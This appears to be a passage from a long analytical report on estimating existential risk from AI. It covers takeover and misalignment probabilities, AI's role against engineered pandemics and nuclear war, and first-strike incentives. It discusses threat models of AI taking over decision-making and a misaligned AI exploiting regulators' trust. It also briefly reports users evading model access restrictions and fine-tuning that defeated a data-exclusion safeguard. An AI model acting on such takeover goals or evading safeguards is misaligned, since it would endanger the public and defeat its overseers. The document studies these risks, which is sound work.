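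Double counting can also happen when a model subtracts lost protection in worlds where humanity is already extinct. Take the earlier example, in which the risk from other sources over a century is 9.5% without AI and 2% with successful AI, and add a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes extinction at launch. The total risk with AI is 10% plus 2% of the remaining 90%, or 11.8%. Adding another 0.95 points (10% of 9.5%) for the misaligned AI's failure to protect against other risks would count the same worlds twice, because the AI has already caused extinction in them.

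Sorting catastrophes by when they happen avoids both mistakes. Anything that destroys humanity during the launch counts toward the probability of the first outcome in the table. Any later catastrophe counts toward the hazard hⱼ, whatever its cause, so hⱼ includes AI's own continuing dangers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction between state and transition risk to AI itself: operating a model carries a state risk, and advancing to a stronger one carries a transition risk. Developing AI more slowly adds months of state risk but leaves the transition risk unchanged.

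A total can also omit a catastrophe that neither of two definitions covers. Gan counts only an irreversible loss of human control, and represents the rival only as a limit on how long development can take. In the paper's scenario, which relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development goes at full speed. It falls to 8% if the developer does safety research first and that research is just productive enough to meet the paper's limits on risk and delay. Adding either figure to a background hazard estimated for a world without advanced AI leaves out the terrorists' virus, because the virus involves no loss of control over AI but would not have happened without advanced AI.

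*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation, and irreversible human disempowerment. It notes that humanity has to avoid all three. Their probabilities can't simply be added because the outcomes can overlap, since people who have permanently lost power may later die out. The paper also separates catastrophes from existential outcomes. The risk of reaching an existential outcome through a catastrophe is the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it then becomes existential.

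### Published attempts to divide the outcomes

A 2023 contest entry on an online forum used a similar two-step calculation to compare loss of control over AI with other AI catastrophes. It defined loss of control as people no longer being able to limit, redirect or stop an AI's actions. The other category included stable dictatorship, as well as pandemics and nuclear wars that AI makes more likely while people still control it. The entrants estimated a 5.7% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe from loss of control and a 6.0% chance of one from the other category. Both estimates are conditional on someone developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI that can do all valuable cognitive work as well as a human professional) by 2070.

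The entrants began with two forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus. One gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and the other gave a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. They multiplied these to get 17%, then divided that by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then. They split the 26% into sixteen scenarios according to how intense the competition was, how fast AI advanced, whether one system or several dominated, and whether the AI was aligned. For each scenario, they judged how much of the risk came from loss of control and how likely humanity was to recover.

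Loss of control accounted for 35% of the catastrophes but almost half of the unrecoverable ones, because the entrants thought humanity would fail to recover from 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes, compared with 35% of the others. They assigned each mixed case to a single category to avoid double counting. For example, they counted a nuclear war as loss of control if a misaligned AI brought it about by corrupting public information.

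The entry allows alignment to depend on control structure. Multiplying out its probabilities gives a 69% chance of misalignment under intense competition and 57% under mild competition. But these probabilities are conditional on a catastrophe having happened, so they can't be used as the qⱼ in the formula, which must also cover worlds where things go well.

The 26% starting figure is also doubtful. It assumes that AI causes no catastrophe if AGI arrives after 2070 or never. It also comes from a forecast about mass deaths, but the entrants applied it to dictatorships that might kill far fewer people. They described their inputs as best guesses with considerable uncertainty, so the similarity of 5.7% and 6.0% is only weak evidence that the two risks are the same size. The figures do suggest that an estimate covering only misalignment could miss a large part of the danger. The entry estimates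 the pandemics and wars that AI would cause but not those it would prevent, so it can't be used to estimate AI's protective value.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide outcomes by whether AI takes over and whether it stays aligned. In their model, p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within some period, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over decision-making. After a takeover, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at first can't correct them when circumstances change. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

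p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If a takeover is certain and p₃ and p₄ are both 30%, this comes to 51%, well above the 30% risk of initial misalignment.

In several of their scenarios, the disaster comes later. An AI might care about most of what people need but leave out something essential, such as fresh water, and stop supplying it once technology makes that possible. It might create a dangerous new good that it wrongly counts as beneficial, or stop working after people have come to depend on it. In another scenario, the side effects of economic growth raise the yearly risk of extinction and the AI does nothing to reduce it. If the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, expected survival is √(π/2εg), where g is the growth rate and ε measures how strongly consumption adds to the risk. With ε at 0.0001, humanity can expect about 560 years at 5% growth and about 230 at 30%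 growth. The simple formula 1/hⱼ doesn't apply to outcomes like these, so a model has to include how the hazard changes over time.

Growiec and Prettner find that a planner should accept less than a 1 in 100,000 risk of immediate extinction, even if AI raises growth to 30% a year. Jones uses the same curve for the value of consumption, but his planner accepts a 4.9% risk. The difference comes largely from how well off Growiec and Prettner assume people already are. Their results imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption they need to survive, which puts them at 99.998% of the highest possible wellbeing, so more growth can add almost nothing. If people started with 50 times what they need to survive, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 1%.

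Their model does not divide outcomes by which people control the AI. If people still direct the AI, all three aligned outcomes in the earlier table belong to the model's branch without a takeover, where they assume that AI poses no existential risk. They acknowledge that their estimate understates the total risk from AI because it leaves out deliberate misuse.

They think AI could lower the risk of other catastrophes by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament, but could also raise it by designing pathogens or helping a nuclear conflict to escalate, and that it is unclear which effect would be larger. They expect either effect to be tiny compared with the danger from AI itself. They think humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, and that nuclear and biological weapons might reduce this by a factor of ten or a hundred, whereas AI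 without guaranteed alignment would probably reduce it to decades.

Those decades can describe only the outcomes in which alignment fails. With p₃ and p₄ at 30%, as in the same estimate, there is a 49% chance that the AI stays aligned for good. If humanity then faced a background hazard of 0.001% a year, that outcome alone would add 49,000 years to expected survival. At that hazard, expected survival could be under a century only if the chance of lasting alignment were below 0.1%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher cannot dismiss the background hazard as too small to matter, because that hazard determines how long humanity survives if alignment lasts.

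## Protection against engineered pandemics

By Toby Ord's estimates, an engineered pandemic is more than thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe this century. If that is roughly right, much of any protection AI can offer has to be against biological threats. The usual example is an AI that designs a vaccine in days, which would still require somebody to notice the pathogen and people to test, make and deliver the vaccine. Until the vaccine is delivered, only masks, clean air and distance can slow the spread.

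### Noticing the pathogen

An airborne virus that caused no symptoms for years could infect most of the world before anyone knew it was dangerous. HIV spread for decades before scientists discovered it in the 1980s. The best current method for catching such a pathogen early is metagenomic sequencing. It reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so nobody has to know in advance what to look for.

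*The four pillars*, an essay on biodefence from the online forum LessWrong, says this kind of monitoring should aim to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it. If infections double every three days, a month is ten doublings, so the pathogen has to be detected by the time about one person in a thousand, or eight million people, have caught it. The essay estimates that a first programme would cost less than about $100 million a year.

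AI can speed up the analysis by picking out suspicious sequences from many ordinary ones. The essay predicts that this will favour defenders, because an AI that can redesign a pathogen to escape screening should also be able to do the screening, and checking is generally easier than inventing. That is plausible as long as the defenders have a model as good as the attacker's. But AI doesn't collect the sewage samples, and it can't make a health ministry act on a warning. A narrow tool is enough for this step, and it mainly lacks public funding.

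### Designing and testing a vaccine

AI-designed vaccines have reached human trials, with weak results so far. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used machine learning to design an antigen, the part of a vaccine that the immune system learns to attack. They wanted it to work against a group of coronaviruses, including those that cause SARS and COVID-19. According to Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials*, 39 healthy volunteers received it without safety problems, but their immune response was modest and varied considerably. Antibodies against two recent COVID variants rose slightly, while those against the original strain and the SARS virus changed little. The result is hard to interpret because all the volunteers had already had two or three COVID vaccinations.

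Animal results had looked better. *A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2* reports that guinea pigs given an antigen of this kind produced neutralising antibodies against both viruses. A second human trial with about 200 people should give a clearer answer, according to MyJoyOnline's *'World-first' vaccine designed by artificial intelligence*.

Even with a perfect vaccine design, most of the wait for a vaccine would remain, as an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo showed in 2026. Officials declared the outbreak in May. No approved vaccine existed for the virus that caused it, Bundibugyo. Scientists at the University of Oxford took a vaccine from concept to clinical trial in eight weeks, according to Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*. Much of the design already existed because they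 used the same delivery system as the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. Reuters' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026) reports that their partner, the Serum Institute of India, made about 620,000 doses within two weeks.

The trial testing whether this vaccine protects people began only on 30 November. When the first volunteer in Oxford received it, Congo had a little over 2,500 confirmed cases. By 30 November it had more than 12,100, with nearly 6,000 deaths, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026). So about four in five of the cases came after scientists had a vaccine that might have prevented some of them, though nobody yet knows whether it works. If AI had cut the eight weeks of development to one day, it would have saved less than a third of the time between the declaration in May and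 the trial in November.

Efficacy trials are slow because researchers need participants who are at risk, and then have to wait to see who falls ill. An outbreak can also end before a trial starts. Graphic Online's *Uganda begins Ebola vaccine trial after new outbreak* recounts that this happened in Uganda's 2022 outbreak of the Sudan strain of Ebola, even though a candidate vaccine was available. When the strain returned, researchers gave the first dose the week after the first patient died. They could start that soon because people quickly briefed the staff, arranged the logistics and wrote the protocols, and AI can help with the protocols.

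A far more capable system might predict a vaccine's effects in the human body well enough for regulators to shorten trials. Alignment matters more here than at any other step, because regulators would be approving an injection for billions of people based on an AI's predictions, and a misaligned system could exploit that trust to do enormous harm.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants to have new vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a threat. An infection that doubled every three days, with nothing to slow it, would spread from one person to eight billion in 99 days. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but against a very fast pathogen, a vaccine that met CEPI's target would still come too late for many people.

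### Making and delivering the doses

Manufacturing was quick in the Ebola case because CEPI and its partners accepted the risk of making doses that might prove useless. CEPI committed up to $8.6 million. AI and robots could make factories faster and cheaper, but someone still has to pay for a vaccine against a disease whose victims are mostly poor.

Delivery depends even less on intelligence. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) describes a remote region where violence, some of it against health workers, hampers the response, and where new cases keep appearing among people nobody was monitoring. Aid workers welcomed the vaccine trial, but some worried that the countries that need the vaccine might not be able to afford it. AI might help predict where the virus will spread next, but it would not make the region safe or the vaccine affordable,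 so the condition that matters at this step is access for every country.

### Defences that work against any pathogen

A vaccine also has to match its target. According to *The four pillars*, Soviet weapons scientists tried to combine smallpox with Ebola, and they engineered plague bacteria to resist more than 15 kinds of antibiotics. Even if defenders prepare a countermeasure for every known threat, they can never be sure that they have covered every possible one.

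The researcher Carl Shulman argued in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020) that cheap sequencing, physical barriers and robots could together let the world immediately contain any new pathogen, whether natural or engineered.

Shulman expected sequencing to become cheap enough to monitor individual buildings, for example by testing the water that condenses in their air conditioning. If everyone could also test frequently, infected people could isolate before passing the disease on. In the Italian town of Vò, universal testing in 2020 found that 3% of people had COVID-19. Ten days later the figure was 0.3%, and then it fell to zero. He thought many countries would probably have enough sequencing capacity to do this continuously by 2050.

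He modeled his barriers on the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, where filters, air pressure and protective suits keep accidents down to one in hundreds of worker-years. They cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot, about the price of housing in San Francisco. He guessed that with years of warning, some rich countries could live to a similar standard using existing technology, but only with an effort on the scale of the Second World War. No government would pay for that to guard against a speculative threat. He therefore looked to a much richer world that advanced AI and robotics might create, where robots could also do the jobs that expose people to infection.

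If this worked, biological risk would last only from the invention of the weapons until the defences spread, instead of remaining a constant yearly hazard. Shulman thought humanity would probably get through that period.

In this argument, AI supplies wealth and labour, and neither requires a superintelligence that looks after everyone. Ordinary economic growth and narrow robots would supply them too, but more slowly. This kind of protection also does not require a dominant power. Shulman wanted sequencing capacity to be local, and a country can filter its own air without inspecting anyone else's laboratories. Some other proposals, by contrast, rely on surveillance by a global authority.

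Cost is a bigger obstacle. Shulman put housing in India at about 100 square feet per person. At laboratory prices, even that much protected space would cost $70,000 to $120,000 per person. He expected mass production to reduce this severalfold, but the price would still be far beyond what most Indians could afford. He acknowledged that distribution might be a problem.

*The four pillars* offers a much cheaper version and makes the best case that nobody needs to wait for advanced AI. Any pathogen has to enter the body to do harm, and the lungs are the hardest route to protect. A reusable rubber respirator costs less than $50, keeps for more than ten years in storage and typically filters out 99% of particles. If it also filters exhaled air, two wearers are protected from each other by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. The essay cites studies suggesting that 12 to 45 million protected workers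 could keep essential US services running while everyone else stayed at home.

It estimates that the country could stockpile 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, less than the $20 to $80 it gives as the current price, although some manufacturers claim to sell them for under $5. It also suggests that people could turn their homes into clean rooms with household materials, for example by making air filters from insulation. Nobody has properly tested this. The only AI involved is a chatbot that might guide people through the work.

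Mirror bacteria are the hardest case for this plan. Scientists could one day build them from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. They might survive in soil and dust, so keeping away from other people would not be enough. A respirator would protect a worker outdoors by a factor of 100, rather than the 10,000 possible when an infected person wears one too, and the essay is less confident that this would be enough. Mirror bacteria might also kill plants, and respirators can't protect crops. A general AI able to invent new countermeasures could help a great deal against such a threat.

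### Whether attackers gain first

Even if narrow tools are enough in the long run, AI may help attackers before anyone has built the defences. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. They were asked how likely it was that an epidemic caused by people, deliberately or by accident, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) reached certain abilities.

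| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on the sale of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the bottom row were closed models that resist attempts to trick them, and laws requiring DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Most participants expected AI to match the top team on the virology test only after 2030, but the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025.

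*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a separate model and reaches similar numbers for lone attackers. If AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. An epidemic of that size would be far from causing extinction, so neither set of figures can serve directly as a background hazard.

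A laboratory experiment gives some reason to lower these estimates, at least for 2025 models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading LLMs, with the usual safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

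With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (slightly less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely).

The result weakens the inference from a high score on a virology test to a fivefold rise in risk, because the models of that time did well on such tests but gave novices little practical help. But newer models have since replaced them, and the trial included no trained scientists. It measured help with tasks an attacker might need, so it can't show how much AI speeds up vaccine development.

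Trained users may be the greater worry. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes scientists who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and hid the purpose of their research. The company banned their accounts but said it was uncertain what the scientists were trying to do. In May 2026, one scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research could lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

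In the forecasting study's influenza scenario, safeguards removed almost 90% of the risk that AI added, but the total was still 0.4%, slightly above the original 0.3%. Preventing AI from making pandemics more likely is very valuable. However, AI would protect against pandemics only if it pushed the risk below 0.3%, and it can do that only by improving the defences.

### Who may use the models

Companies now reserve some of their most capable AI models for biology for approved users. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, in April 2026 but did not release it publicly. In May it began offering free access to selected developers and government partners. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* explains that frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage" defenders. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026)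 lists US agencies and allied governments among the intended users. CEPI is also using the model, including in its work on the Bundibugyo outbreak, so countries outside that group can benefit indirectly.

A government can restrict access much more abruptly. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took two new models offline in June 2026 to comply with a US order that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of approved organisations use one of the models again. The government issued the order for cybersecurity reasons, but it could use the same power to end a foreign vaccine laboratory's access during an epidemic.

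Restrictions also become less effective as others copy the technology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, notes that an open-source rival to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, appeared within six months. It had comparable abilities and took a quarter of the computing power to train. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. One common safeguard is to leave dangerous data out of a model's training. The paper describes researchers who defeated this safeguard by training the model further on data from 110 viruses that infect humans.

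Closed access may therefore give defenders only months, which would help if they used the time to build lasting protection. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good candidate because it can stop attackers regardless of which AI model they used. Proposals from Harvard's Belfer Center would require screening for every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), with an AI system to detect dangerous sequences split across several orders. The rules would start in the United States and spread by treaty. Until they spread, an attacker could order from a country without them.

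### How much depends on alignment

Most protection against a pandemic started by people does not depend on an aligned general AI. Sequencing, respirators, air filters and DNA screening need narrow tools and public money. They would also be available if superintelligence were delayed, so it cannot be credited with all the protection they give. Alignment does matter for current models, because the safeguards in the forecasting study work only if a model follows its developer's rules when a user tries to trick it.

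Alignment matters much more if the attacker is an AI. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the programmer Vitalik Buterin argues that even then, defences could raise the chance of failure enough that the AI might not attack. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3 and a stronger immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. That would just about stop measles, in which one case can infect 12 to 18 other people if nobody is immune.

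Buterin accepts that these arguments are speculative. His defences also work only if local authorities run them with systems that the hostile AI can't take over, and if people want to defend themselves. If one AI ran every country's air filters and virus detectors, it could switch them off before releasing a pathogen. An aligned AI in the same position might protect people very well, but they would have no second line of defence if its alignment failed.

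The distribution of protection matters more if the aim is to prevent deaths than if it is to prevent extinction. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens, about 16 million people or 0.2% of the world's population according to *The four pillars*. If the shelters held and the food lasted, that might be enough for humanity to survive and rebuild, and the outcome could still count as a win in Binder's model even if almost everyone else died. If the aim is to reduce deaths, as in Bostrom's and Jones's models, a defence confined to rich countries would leave out more than four-fifths of the people it could have saved.

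## Protection against nuclear war

Protection against nuclear war, such as a national network of shelters, does more to prevent deaths than to prevent extinction. By Ord's estimate, an AI that ended the danger of nuclear war would lower existential risk this century by only a tenth of a percentage point. But a war between great powers could kill hundreds of millions of people. Whether AI makes such a war less likely depends on which states have it and what they do while getting it.

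### The transition and the world after it

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is now 1% a year, rises to 3% a year during a five-year transition to advanced AI, and then falls permanently to 0.1% a year. The chance of war during those five years rises from about 5% to 14%. After the transition, it takes about 11 years for the chance of having avoided war since the transition began to be as high as it would have been without AI. If the risk during the transition is instead 10% a year, the chance of war in those five years is 41%, and catching up takes about 53 years.

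As in the earlier four-outcome example, the same gamble can look bad over a few years and good over the very long run. If AI is equally likely to multiply the yearly risk of nuclear war by ten or to divide it by ten, the average risk during a short transition is about five times today's, but once the world has settled, the expected time until a war is about five times longer than at today's risk. One can therefore consistently expect AI to make nuclear war more likely over the next decade and to prevent it in the long run.

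### Warning and crisis advice

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Two months later, the Soviet government seriously considered whether a NATO exercise might be cover for a real attack. AI that interpreted sensor data more accurately, or gave leaders a better account of what an opponent was doing, could make such mistakes rarer.

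AI that warns of missile attacks is safest when both sides have it. A state gains when its rival has reliable warning, because a rival that believes a false alarm may fire real missiles. Alignment also matters, because leaders in a crisis need a system that reports how uncertain its assessments are, and a misaligned adviser could persuade them to go to war.

Better warning systems can make war more likely if people trust them too much. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* says improved detection could strengthen deterrence, but only if governments manage hazards such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without question. If new software cut false alarms to a tenth of their former number, but leaders became twenty times as likely to fire when an alarm came, the risk of accidental war would double.

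The usual safeguard is to leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a person. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in this decision (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient because the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or rules for applying it. Advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative also warn that a person may make the final decision using information that AI has made unreliable (NTI 2025).

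Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident states are that they could retaliate after an attack, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. Other military uses of AI could destroy that confidence.

### Finding and destroying an opponent's weapons

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In the *Foreign Affairs* article "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed whether AI could remove this ability. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, they said they think this would be very hard, because an attacker would have to destroy nearly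 every weapon at almost the same moment without ever having tested the plan.

Submarines are the biggest obstacle. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be ruinous. If a state has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%. A breakthrough that exposed every submarine at once would improve these odds, but a countermeasure that fooled the new sensors could hide several at once.

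AI is better suited to finding missile launchers that move by road, because governments already collect more images and signals than their analysts can study. But defenders can hide launchers under netting, build decoys or drive faster without AI as good as the attacker's. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may help deception more than detection and so leave deterrence intact.

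Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear deterrence, and the hardest to assess. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

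In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) replies that the real obstacle has been cost, and that AI could cut the cost of designing and building military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites that spot submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would also allow smaller warheads. He thinks this could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one.

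### Missile defence

A shield against a full nuclear attack has to track hundreds of missiles flying at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy mentions an American proposal that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help identify decoys and predict flight paths. Rivals could respond by hiding the data it needs, or by delivering warheads some other way, such as with the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing, which can supposedly travel thousands of miles.

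A missile shield that fails against a full attack may still work against a weakened one. Suppose a state has 300 missiles and its rival's shield stops 90% of incoming missiles. If the state fires them all first, 30 get through. If the rival fires first and destroys 270 of them on the ground, only three of the remaining 30 get through. The shield protects the rival best when the rival attacks first, even if its government built the shield only for protection.

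Pimpale's case depends heavily on the price of such a shield. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the state building missiles wins the race. If AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the state building the shield wins. But that would take a hundredfold reduction, and he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make an interceptor cost as much as a missile. Cheap decoys would then give the advantage back to the state building missiles.

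Pimpale's evidence also doesn't support a tenfold reduction in costs. Research and administration make up between half and two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. He expects some savings there, since a $100,000 navigation device for satellites may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. He has identified a real danger but has not shown that it will arrive by the mid-2030s.

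### One side or both

If only one side can disarm its opponent, it gains enormous leverage. The other side will spread out its launchers, let lower-ranking officers fire them, or prepare to launch as soon as sensors report an attack. Each step makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of an accident. If both sides can disarm each other, a crisis becomes even more dangerous, because the side that waits may be disarmed.

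If both sides had missile shields that could stop a full attack, neither could do much with its missiles, although conventional war might then become more tempting. The danger comes before then, because the side that finishes its shield first can threaten the other. This is why the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972.

Alignment does little to remove these dangers. An aligned targeting system finds submarines for the government that owns it, and the other side fears it because it is reliable. It might prevent a war by reporting to an overconfident president how uncertain its results were. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI's claim to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and this caution protects China as well as the United States.

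The most important question about timing is whether AI gives one state an advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would see a new fleet of satellites and have years to respond, but they might not notice that a state's AI had become much better at analysing intelligence the state already held. Winter-Levy therefore accepts that very fast progress could create dangerous periods of temporary advantage, though he expects politics and military bureaucracy to slow any government that wanted to exploit one.

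A window might also matter before an attacker could destroy a rival's entire arsenal. Some strategists think 10% of an arsenal is enough to deter anyone. Others see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, a view that long-standing American policy supports, and they would value an AI that could destroy most of a rival's missiles. Winter-Levy and Pimpale disagree about how likely a disarming strike is, but both expect the fear of one to drive an arms race. That could raise the risk of war even if second-strike forces remain safe.

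### A lead large enough to end deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two advantages that AI might give a state. With new cyberweapons or drones, a state could dominate its rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear those weapons and could decide its rivals' fate. They think a state that alone possessed superintelligence might gain such a monopoly, because superintelligence would speed up every later military invention.

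History gives some reason to doubt that a technical lead translates so directly into power. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but still can't make it give way on issues it cares about. For several years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it did not use them to impose its will on the Soviet Union. Neither case settles the matter, because North Korea has kept its deterrent and the early American arsenal was small compared with what a superintelligence might design.

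Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that this uncertainty creates a dilemma for anyone who hopes to win the AI race. If deterrence survives, the winner won't rule the world. If it looks likely to fail, the losers will take very risky steps to save it, endangering everyone, including the winner.

A dominant state with an aligned AI could make nuclear war extremely unlikely, but it would set the terms, so other states would have good reason to act before that happened.

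### Why a rival might attack first

War harms both sides, so there is usually some settlement both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon identified three reasons rational states may still fail to reach one. They may be unable to trust each other's promises, they may hide or exaggerate their strength, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide.

Rapid progress in AI worsens the first two problems most. A state about to become much stronger can promise restraint, but nobody will be able to make it keep the promise. Its real strength may be in software, which satellites can't photograph. A dispute over whether anyone should build superintelligence might also be hard to settle by compromise. Beyond these rational causes of war, leaders under stress may misread an unprecedented situation, hope to gain personally from a war, or refuse out of national pride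 to give up any sovereignty.

These causes require different remedies. Sometimes no stable peace is possible, for instance because each side could disarm the other. In other cases, a good settlement exists, but leaders can't find it or learn to trust it in time. AI could help in the second case by proposing bargains or checking compliance, but governments may not trust it to do so until after the most dangerous years.

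A small example shows why better alignment can make an attack more attractive. State A is building a powerful AI, and state B must decide whether to wait or attack the project. The numbers are invented and represent how much each state values each outcome.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| The project fails harmlessly and the balance of power survives | 100 | 100 |
| The AI obeys A, and A dominates B | 150 | 20 |
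| The AI obeys A, and A shares power | 120 | 90 |
| B attacks before the AI is ready | 40 | 60 |

Let p be the chance that the AI works and obeys A. If B expects A to dominate, waiting is worth 100(1 − p) + 20p, or 100 − 80p, to B. Attacking is worth 60, so it is the better choice for B if p is above 50%. B holds back when p is 30%, because waiting is worth 76, but attacks when alignment is perfect and p is 100%, because waiting is then worth 20.

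This assumes that an AI that doesn't obey A does no harm. If it would kill everyone, and both states value that at zero, waiting is worth only 20p. Better alignment raises that value, but B should still attack at any level of alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that a rival's project threatens real states whether the rival loses control of its AI or keeps it.

Both states would prefer sharing power to an attack. But once A has the AI, dominating is worth 150 to A and sharing only 120, so B has reason to doubt any promise to share. With perfect alignment, B should wait only if it thinks A is more than 57% likely to keep its word. Better alignment can't solve this problem, because B is worried about A's intentions. An AI that reliably refused to help A dominate others would solve it, if B could verify that the AI would refuse.

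A secure deterrent also changes the result. If B's nuclear forces would survive anything A's AI could do, falling behind might be worth 70 to B instead of 20. Waiting would then be better for B than attacking at every value of p, as long as a failed project did no harm.

Even with aligned AI, the danger of war may be worst when progress is neither very fast nor very slow, because a state could then see that it is losing and still have time to act. One argument that aligned AI would not greatly increase the risk of war covers only the two extremes. If progress is very fast, the weaker state may have no useful attack to make. If it is slow, both states keep similar abilities, and neither has much to gain by attacking at any particular moment. The argument about fast progress is weaker for a state with nuclear weapons, which can do terrible damage even from far behind. An AI that obeys at one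 level of capability may also stop obeying as the race pushes its developers to make it more powerful.

### Deterrence by sabotage

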